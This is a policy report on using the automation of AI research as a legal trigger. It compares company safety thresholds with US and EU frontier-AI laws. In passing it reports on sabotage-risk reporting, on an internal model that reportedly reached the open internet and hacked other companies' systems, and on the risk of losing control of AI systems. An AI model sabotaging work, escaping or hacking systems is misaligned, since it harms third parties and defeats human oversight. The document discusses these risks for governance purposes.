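# AI research automation as a trigger for legal obligations

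## What a research automation trigger is and why it is proposed

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. A research automation trigger is a rule that places a new legal duty on a company once AI systems do a stated share of its research or speed up its progress by a stated amount. The company might have to report more, set aside computing power for safety research, or delay a new model. Current laws on advanced AI mostly select models by the computing power used to train them. A research automation trigger would instead depend on what models do inside the company, where developers first use them.

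AI systems already do a substantial amount of AI research and development. In August 2026, they completed 26% of this work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The nonprofit METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress was running at about twice its earlier pace, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

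### The stages of AI research

An AI research project has four stages. First, researchers choose an idea to test, such as a new way of ordering the training data. Second, they design an experiment that would show whether the idea works. Third, they run the experiment, which means writing the code, starting the training run and fixing what breaks. Fourth, they read the results, decide whether to believe them and pick the next step. An AI system has taken over a stage when a person supplies only the goal and the system finds the method.

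AI research automation has advanced furthest in running experiments. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up by anything close to 52 times.

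There is less evidence that AI can design experiments. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and let them propose and test their own hypotheses. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

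Humans still supply most of the judgement, which the first and last stages need most. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong path, and had models suggest a next step. A second model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. But in a separate set of moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. These results look more like evidence that the models can catch mistakes than that they have good research judgement.

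Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen made the same distinction between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce any number of both.

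### Three things a law might target

The share of work automated can be measured by, for example, the fraction of code that AI systems write or the fraction of tasks they finish alone. Acceleration is the speed of AI progress as a multiple of its speed in a stated earlier period, so 2x means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. A law could use any of these as its trigger, and its duties would begin at very different times depending on which one it used.

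People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely, which would be a problem in a statute. Two researchers at METR (2026) noted that some writers apply it to any feedback from models to better models, while others reserve it for growth that needs no people at all. They and their co-authors stopped using it as a technical term. Cunningham, one of the two, surveys the vocabulary since 1965 in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and quotes Clark using the term in two senses. In the "maximalist" sense, an AI system designs its own successor. In the "prosaic" sense, the productivity of AI companies compounds, which is the same as acceleration. A company whose productivity was compounding could therefore truthfully deny recursive self-improvement in the maximalist sense.

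A high share can also go with little acceleration. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent writing code, and that AI systems take over all the coding and do it ten times faster. The coding now takes 4 days, while thinking, waiting for training runs and checking results still take 60. The project takes 64 days, so the team moves about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the team would move only about 1.7 times as fast. It would therefore meet a threshold of "90% of code" but not one of 2x acceleration.

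In computer science, Amdahl's law holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic has encountered this effect, as its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. In a note on Anthropic's output, a researcher at METR (2026) also raised the possibility that much of the extra code is low-stakes work that nobody would have written before, with perhaps 5% to 20% of the value of ordinary code.

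Speeding up researchers' work speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a rough conversion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI capabilities depend on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to speed up roughly 2- to 3-fold to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises her estimate to perhaps 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

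Estimates vary widely on how much uplift (how much more a researcher gets done with AI help than without it) would double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic has said it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which was around 4x, so about 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a 5-fold speed-up of labour would be enough. Given this disagreement, if a law measured researchers' productivity, regulators could not simply infer the pace of progress from the result.

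### The feedback argument and its doubters

The case for watching research automation in particular is that it could create a feedback loop. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design even better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson developed the idea for present AI companies in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), whose core argument Cunningham quotes. They begin with AI systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. These systems would improve AI software, which would make them more capable or let more of them run on the same chips. The more capable or larger workforce would then improve the software again, without anyone having to build a new factory.

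Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to software research, written *r*. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI define *r* in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*: doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*. If AI systems do all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets twice as many of them run, then efficiency doubles at a steady pace when *r* is exactly 1. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

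Chan and colleagues write this as d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the research labour. The exponent λ reflects how much extra labour helps, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). This growth rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β. The ratio *r* is λ divided by β.

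Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would run at ten times today's pace after about a year and a half. The estimates are weak, though, because Ho and Whitfill used published papers as a stand-in for research effort, and in one of the three fields the 90% interval for *r* runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

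Scarce computing power could undo the result altogether. Testing ideas takes chips as well as researchers, and a larger workforce does not increase the stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate from company spending that computing power has about two-thirds of the weight among the inputs to AI research. In their simplest model with computing power held fixed, this cuts the returns to a third of their previous value, and all their estimates fall below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether extra thinking can replace missing experiments. An explosion is possible if it replaces them easily, but if it replaces them poorly, an explosion needs conditions so favourable that a fixed team of human researchers could have set one off too. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because small experiments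 sometimes predict large-scale results but nobody has shown to what extent.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate, or just take a long time. A large training run can last three months or more, whether a person or an AI designed it. In 16 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers raised technical doubts of this kind about explosive growth. But only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may well take the subject more seriously than those who did not.

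Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. He argues that recent gains come largely from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding, and do not show that models are improving at everything else needed to build a successor. In an experiment he cites, AI agents received the research questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the infrastructure for an experiment, but they did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed. In his view, many copies of one model learning from each other would converge on the same ideas, so someone outside the loop still has to supply variety and judgement.

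This is a good objection to full recursive self-improvement, but a much weaker one to the other two targets. In response to a similar worry, Anthropic says that most AI progress is incremental and that people who only set directions can steer far more work than before. If so, the "self" that improves is the whole company, including its staff, models and computers, and a law can address a company.

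The case for a trigger also doesn't depend on the loop causing an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord allows for cases where the loop only multiplies the speed of progress by a fixed amount, or where the gains soon fade. He is concerned that automation may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. A lasting doubling of the pace, with *r* well below 1, could be enough to have this effect.

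### What Chan and colleagues ask of governments

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues carries weight partly because its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They think research automation has not yet caused one but is probably approaching the point where it could. They fear that capabilities would advance faster than society could adapt, that people would lose control of AI systems they no longer supervise closely, and that whoever led could escape the checks on their power.

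They propose three priorities for governments. The first is to find out what is happening inside companies, by requiring them to report standard measures of automation and of the pace of progress, and perhaps by placing auditors there. The second is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, such as safety conditions for continued development, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and more oversight of data centres used for automated research. The third is to prepare society for the effects, with emergency plans and safeguards against governments' own misuse of AI.

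The argument for a trigger comes from the paper's point that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary lawmaking, so governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. The paper does not settle what evidence should count. It says that policymakers will have to weigh trade-offs in setting thresholds, and acknowledges in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely "remains an area for future work". It also warns that a badly made rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

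Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone can draw such a line well. One forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger directly but is very hard to measure, and a benchmark score that is easy to verify may not track it. Another participant thought AI might reach a threshold set today without much happening, in which case the rule would have held back useful work without any benefit. Five participants preferred mandatory reporting and other forms of transparency to fixed thresholds.

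### The parts of a trigger

Anthropic wrote that a coordinated pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A statute needs more than that. It must name the covered developer (the company to which the law applies), an indicator (the quantity that serves as evidence of automation or acceleration), and a threshold (the value of the indicator at which the trigger applies). The company must report the figure, someone must check it, and someone with legal authority must decide whether the company has crossed the threshold. The duty follows from a decision that it has, and lasts until the company meets the conditions for release.

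For example, a law with a research automation trigger could cover every company whose models are near the frontier of research ability. Each quarter, a company would measure how fast its best model is improving, with the threshold set at twice the average pace of 2024. It would report the result to a public agency, and an outside assessor would compare the report with the company's records. If the agency found that the company had crossed the threshold, the company would have to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research.

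Drafters could most easily go wrong in deciding when the duty ends. If the rule always compares a company's pace of progress with its pace in 2024, and the faster pace is permanent, the duty never ends. If the baseline moves forward each year, a company that doubled its pace and stayed there would be released within a year or so, even if its research were no safer. The duty could instead end once the company has working safeguards, but then someone has to judge the safeguards.

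## The thresholds AI companies have set for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with thresholds that work much like a research automation trigger. Each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether it has crossed them, and can change the wording later. But the companies have had to apply their thresholds to real models, so their experience is the best available guide to how a legal version might work.

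### The wording now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated research in version 3.4, which dates from 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of employing them. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, automation rather than more staff or chips must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

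The doubling applies to the rate of progress, not to researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, or a 9-fold gain overall. A company progressing at double that rate would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

The policy compares progress with two rates rather than with a baseline year. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect today without significant AI help and the fastest rate it ever sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose that models gained 10 points a year on some benchmark scale in the fastest period before AI systems contributed much, and that Anthropic estimates they would now gain only 6 without AI help because the easy ideas have run out. An actual gain of 14 points a year would be more than double the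 6 but less than double the 10, so the company would not have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision when they approve the company's risk reports, which come out every three to six months. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

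Once it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports that an outside expert reviews. None of these plans requires it to slow down. A separate set of recommendations for the whole industry is much more demanding. Under these, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including state-backed hackers and the company's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

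OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement, High and Critical. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and in May 2026 still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' situation in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The framework defines this as either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The second definition means a new generation about every four weeks, at a pace that OpenAI could keep up for several months.

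At the High threshold, OpenAI must protect the model to a set security standard. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and must halt development until it has specified them. This is the strictest duty in any of the three policies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

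OpenAI's Critical threshold has serious gaps. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the framework doesn't define which safeguards would be sufficient at this level, or what separates a "superhuman" research scientist from today's models, which already outperform people at some narrow tasks. Fortune (2025) also reported that under the rewritten framework, OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

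Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google research team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google DeepMind doesn't specify which years count as historical or how much acceleration is substantial.

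The acceleration level is based on what has already happened. To get some warning, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that may reach a level before the next full assessment. But it ties the full assessment to a model's first external release, which is odd for a risk that begins with internal use. To compensate, the company may also use evidence about the pace of its own research.

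Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for the acceleration level and security level 4 for the automation level, on a scale developed by the research institute RAND. It adds that security level 4 must be "taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases such a model or uses it internally in a high-risk way. It can keep developing the model in the meantime. The decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement, but otherwise considers the update an improvement.

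| Threshold | Test | Compared with | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers | Cost of the staff, within a factor of 5 | Planned safeguards and outside review |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress doubles, or the company expects it to | Expected rate without AI help, and fastest past rate without it | Same as above |
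| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong engineer | The same researchers in 2024 | Set security standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent, or a model generation in a fifth of the time | 2024 | Halt until safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has substantially sped up progress | "Historical rates" | Security level 3 and a safety case |
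| Google DeepMind, automation | Model can do all the work of any capabilities team | Similar total cost | Security level 4 and a safety case |

### Comparing the definitions

The companies use three kinds of definition. One kind describes a worker the AI system would replace or match, such as OpenAI's mid-career engineer. This is easy to picture, and a model can meet it before overall progress has sped up much. However, the job keeps changing. If AI systems already write most of the code, a research engineer in 2026 does different work from one in 2024, and the comparison gets harder every year. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by fixing the baseline at 2024, but it then has to estimate how productive its researchers would be with tools they no longer use.

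A whole research team is a higher threshold, because a team also includes the people who choose what to work on. These definitions also limit cost, since a model that could do the work only at an enormous price would not change much, but the limits differ. A model that could replace the entire research staff at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's definition, but four times is hardly the "approximately comparable" cost that Google DeepMind requires. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" could mean one team or every team.

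The third kind of definition concerns the pace of progress, which is closest to the actual worry, but it can detect a speed-up too late. OpenAI rightly calls its five-fold speed-up a lagging indicator. At four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to confirm the speed-up would have trained about three new generations of models by then. Anthropic avoids the wait by also counting expected progress, but it has to rely on its own forecasts.

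To see how much these choices matter, suppose that a model writes nearly all of a company's research code and runs most of its experiments, while people still choose the ideas. The company now makes progress 1.2 times as fast as it ever did without AI help. It expects its next two models to raise this to 2.2 times within a year, and the pace to keep rising after that.

The company has crossed the threshold in Anthropic's policy, because it expects its pace of progress to double, largely through automation. The model has probably reached OpenAI's High threshold but is far from Critical. A step that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes about 17 and would take about 9 next year, which is still more than double the four weeks required for Critical. The model has probably reached neither of Google DeepMind's levels, since people still do part of every team's work and a 20% increase in pace is hard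 to call substantial.

Suppose that a year passes and the forecast turns out half right, with progress reaching 2.2 times the old pace and staying there. Google DeepMind's acceleration level would now apply, on any natural reading of "substantially". But a company that reassessed itself under Anthropic's policy would no longer cross the threshold, because a steady pace does not point to even greater acceleration. The company would have met Anthropic's threshold first and then only Google DeepMind's, even though its situation had become more serious over the year.

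### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but none for AI research. It also called for a safety buffer, so that a model would have to scale up 6-fold before it reached a threshold. Version 2.0, in October 2024, added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It also replaced the 6-fold buffer with informal estimates, because the tests were not good enough to support a precise buffer. The company still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

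In March 2025, version 2.1 split the research threshold in two. A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It would cross the higher one if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case identifying the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

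By early 2026 this duty was close to taking effect. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

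Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and the unconditional promise to keep risks at an acceptable level. Much of what the affirmative case required is now among the recommendations for the industry. Version 3.4 includes the remark that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter duties might be sensible, a description that broadly fits the threshold Anthropic had removed.

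Anthropic argues that one company cannot control the overall risk. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It therefore promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match them. Neither situation covers a close race in which some companies are careless, although Anthropic says it might choose to pause anyway.

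*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a mixed assessment of the rewrite. It says that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice, but it raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, and together they support putting such duties in law. A company that fears falling behind its rivals has good reason to weaken a commitment when the time comes to meet it, and a legal duty that also bound those rivals would remove much of that reason.

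Version 3.0 described the new threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified in April that it meant the pace of progress.

Version 3.4 addressed a harder case in July, in which AI progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools but continues at its old speed with them. The tools have then more than doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic decided that this should not count because the trend might simply continue rather than accelerate. The company wants the threshold to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and it acknowledged in the same note that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". A legislature would face the same difficulty and could not publish a correction every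 few months.

### The declaration of 10 November 2026

Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in the paperwork for its planned stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

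A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety report that accompanies a release) that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because this one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the whole company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

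Letting expectations count makes sense because evidence of faster progress arrives late. In the filing, Anthropic described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the improvement is finished, and any safeguards adopted in response come too late to cover it.

But outsiders can't check an expectation as they can a measurement. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its forecasts for future models are also among the material it kept METR from publishing. This did little harm here, since the company was declaring a threshold against its own interest. But a less willing company could forecast that it will stay just below the threshold, and no outsider could show that it was wrong.

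Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website two days later. This may be partly because several of the measures that the declaration was supposed to set off were already under way. The company had launched its ambitious security projects by April. It had also promised to build an in-house team that could find more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company used an automated system to reach this goal on 6 October for its safeguards against biological weapons.

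It is also unclear whether the declaration starts the stronger duties. Anthropic's promise to delay development applies when it has, or will "imminently" have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic also guarantees full outside review when a risk report covers such a model and omits important information. It has said that Mythos 5.2 is not such a model, and that the company met the threshold because of models that do not yet exist. Anthropic decides whether those models are imminent. A statute would have to state in advance whether its duties apply to a model or to the company.

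The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and its chair Max Tegmark responded to the announcement by criticizing Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, as Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported.

The company took its most substantial step at the end of the month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he leads, had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He presented the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards a law with five elements, one of them "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The company's measures go well beyond those it had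 planned for the threshold. The policy did not clearly require them, so if the threshold contributed to them, it did so by changing what the company's leaders thought was wise.

### Where OpenAI and Google DeepMind stand

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a 2026 model, lists both the acceleration level and the automation level as not reached. "Substantially accelerating" has no figure attached, so outsiders have little basis for agreeing or disagreeing with that assessment. The company says only that it would "aim to" share relevant information with governments if a model reached a level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

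In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, OpenAI rated the model below High for self-improvement. Several stronger models have followed. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that, in the system card for the later GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no external evaluator had tested.

OpenAI's approach to cybersecurity suggests how it might handle a borderline case of self-improvement. After tests of a new model's hacking skills, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", although it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. This approach requires the company to show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic, by contrast, concluded in February that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its old research threshold, even though it found this increasingly hard to rule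 out. If OpenAI applied its cybersecurity standard to self-improvement, it could rate a model Critical well before anyone had measured a five-fold speed-up.

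## What current law covers and what bills would add

None of the main AI laws in the United States or Europe imposes a duty because AI systems have taken over a share of AI research or sped it up. These laws cover research automation only through the harm it might lead to. Several proposals in Washington would go further, and one bill from June 2026 contains something close to a research automation trigger.

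### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer has extra duties if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

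These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must cover how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it decides whether to use a model extensively in-house, and how it manages catastrophic risk from that use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. The public doesn't see these summaries. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of internal-use assessments from public disclosure among the changes made to the bill.

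California's SB 53 comes close to covering research automation because it addresses companies' internal use of models, which is where that automation happens. But the law defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, a model must help someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A doubling of the pace of research is not such an incident, so a company could hand all its research to AI systems without taking on extra obligations under SB 53, as long as it reasonably judged that no such incident was foreseeable.

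SB 53 could give some legal force to the thresholds companies set for themselves. If a company includes a threshold for automated research in the framework it publishes under the law, the company must comply with that threshold, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't require a company to include such a threshold, and a company can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For the smallest company with these duties, the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

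New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law, with the same computing-power and revenue tests and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

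New York's version is stricter in a few ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and they need the regulator's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to ask for figures on research automation without a new statute, whereas in California the legislature would have to act. Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

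The California and New York laws "do not require any disclosures specific to automated R&D", according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 23 recommendations from the think tank Institute for Progress. The paper adds that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Most kinds of critical safety incident in the two laws involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a serious failure inside a research system can easily fail to qualify. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 might help, since they cover employees who reasonably believe that their company's automated research creates a catastrophic danger.

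### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines since 2 August 2026. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Under the Act, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria that include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many businesses use it. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider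 a designation after six months. While the classification lasts, the company must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The EU AI Act's procedure for classifying models as posing systemic risk has several of the parts that a research automation trigger would need, including an easy first test, a chance to rebut the result, and an official who can overrule the threshold in either direction. The Commission may also change the threshold and add indicators as technology develops, without new legislation. It could therefore add an indicator of research automation, but this would be used to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The Act has no separate duties for a company whose research has sped up.

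The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act goes a little further. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research appears only in an appendix, among the model capabilities that signatories should consider as possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories must also define risk tiers and, where possible, estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The Code doesn't require a tier for automated research, but a company that defined one would then have to forecast when its models would reach it.

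### Why these laws count computing power

Before training starts, a company knows how much computing power it will use, because it has to reserve the chips. It cannot yet test the model's abilities. The EU's two-week deadline relies on companies knowing the amount of computing power in advance, as the deadline can begin to run before training ends.

Computing power is also easy to measure. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and pass a total of 10^26 after about 145 days. An inspector could check that total against the number of chips, the length of the run and the electricity bill without knowing anything about the model.

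SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company could tell in advance that a definition covers it, how simple that would be to determine, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. A research automation test would do badly on all three criteria. A company finds out what a model can do for its research only after training it, assessing this takes judgement, and most of the evidence is in the company's own records. If the department followed the criteria closely, it would probably never recommend such a test, even if it agreed that the test was a better measure of the danger.

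### What computing power misses

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore calls computing power "an imperfect proxy for capability". It would use 10^26 operations as an entry threshold but require the regulator to adjust the figure regularly and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

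Fixed compute thresholds would become outdated sooner if research automation sped up AI progress, as lawmakers worry it will. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations in about two years. If AI systems doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency rose nine-fold a year, this would take about one year.

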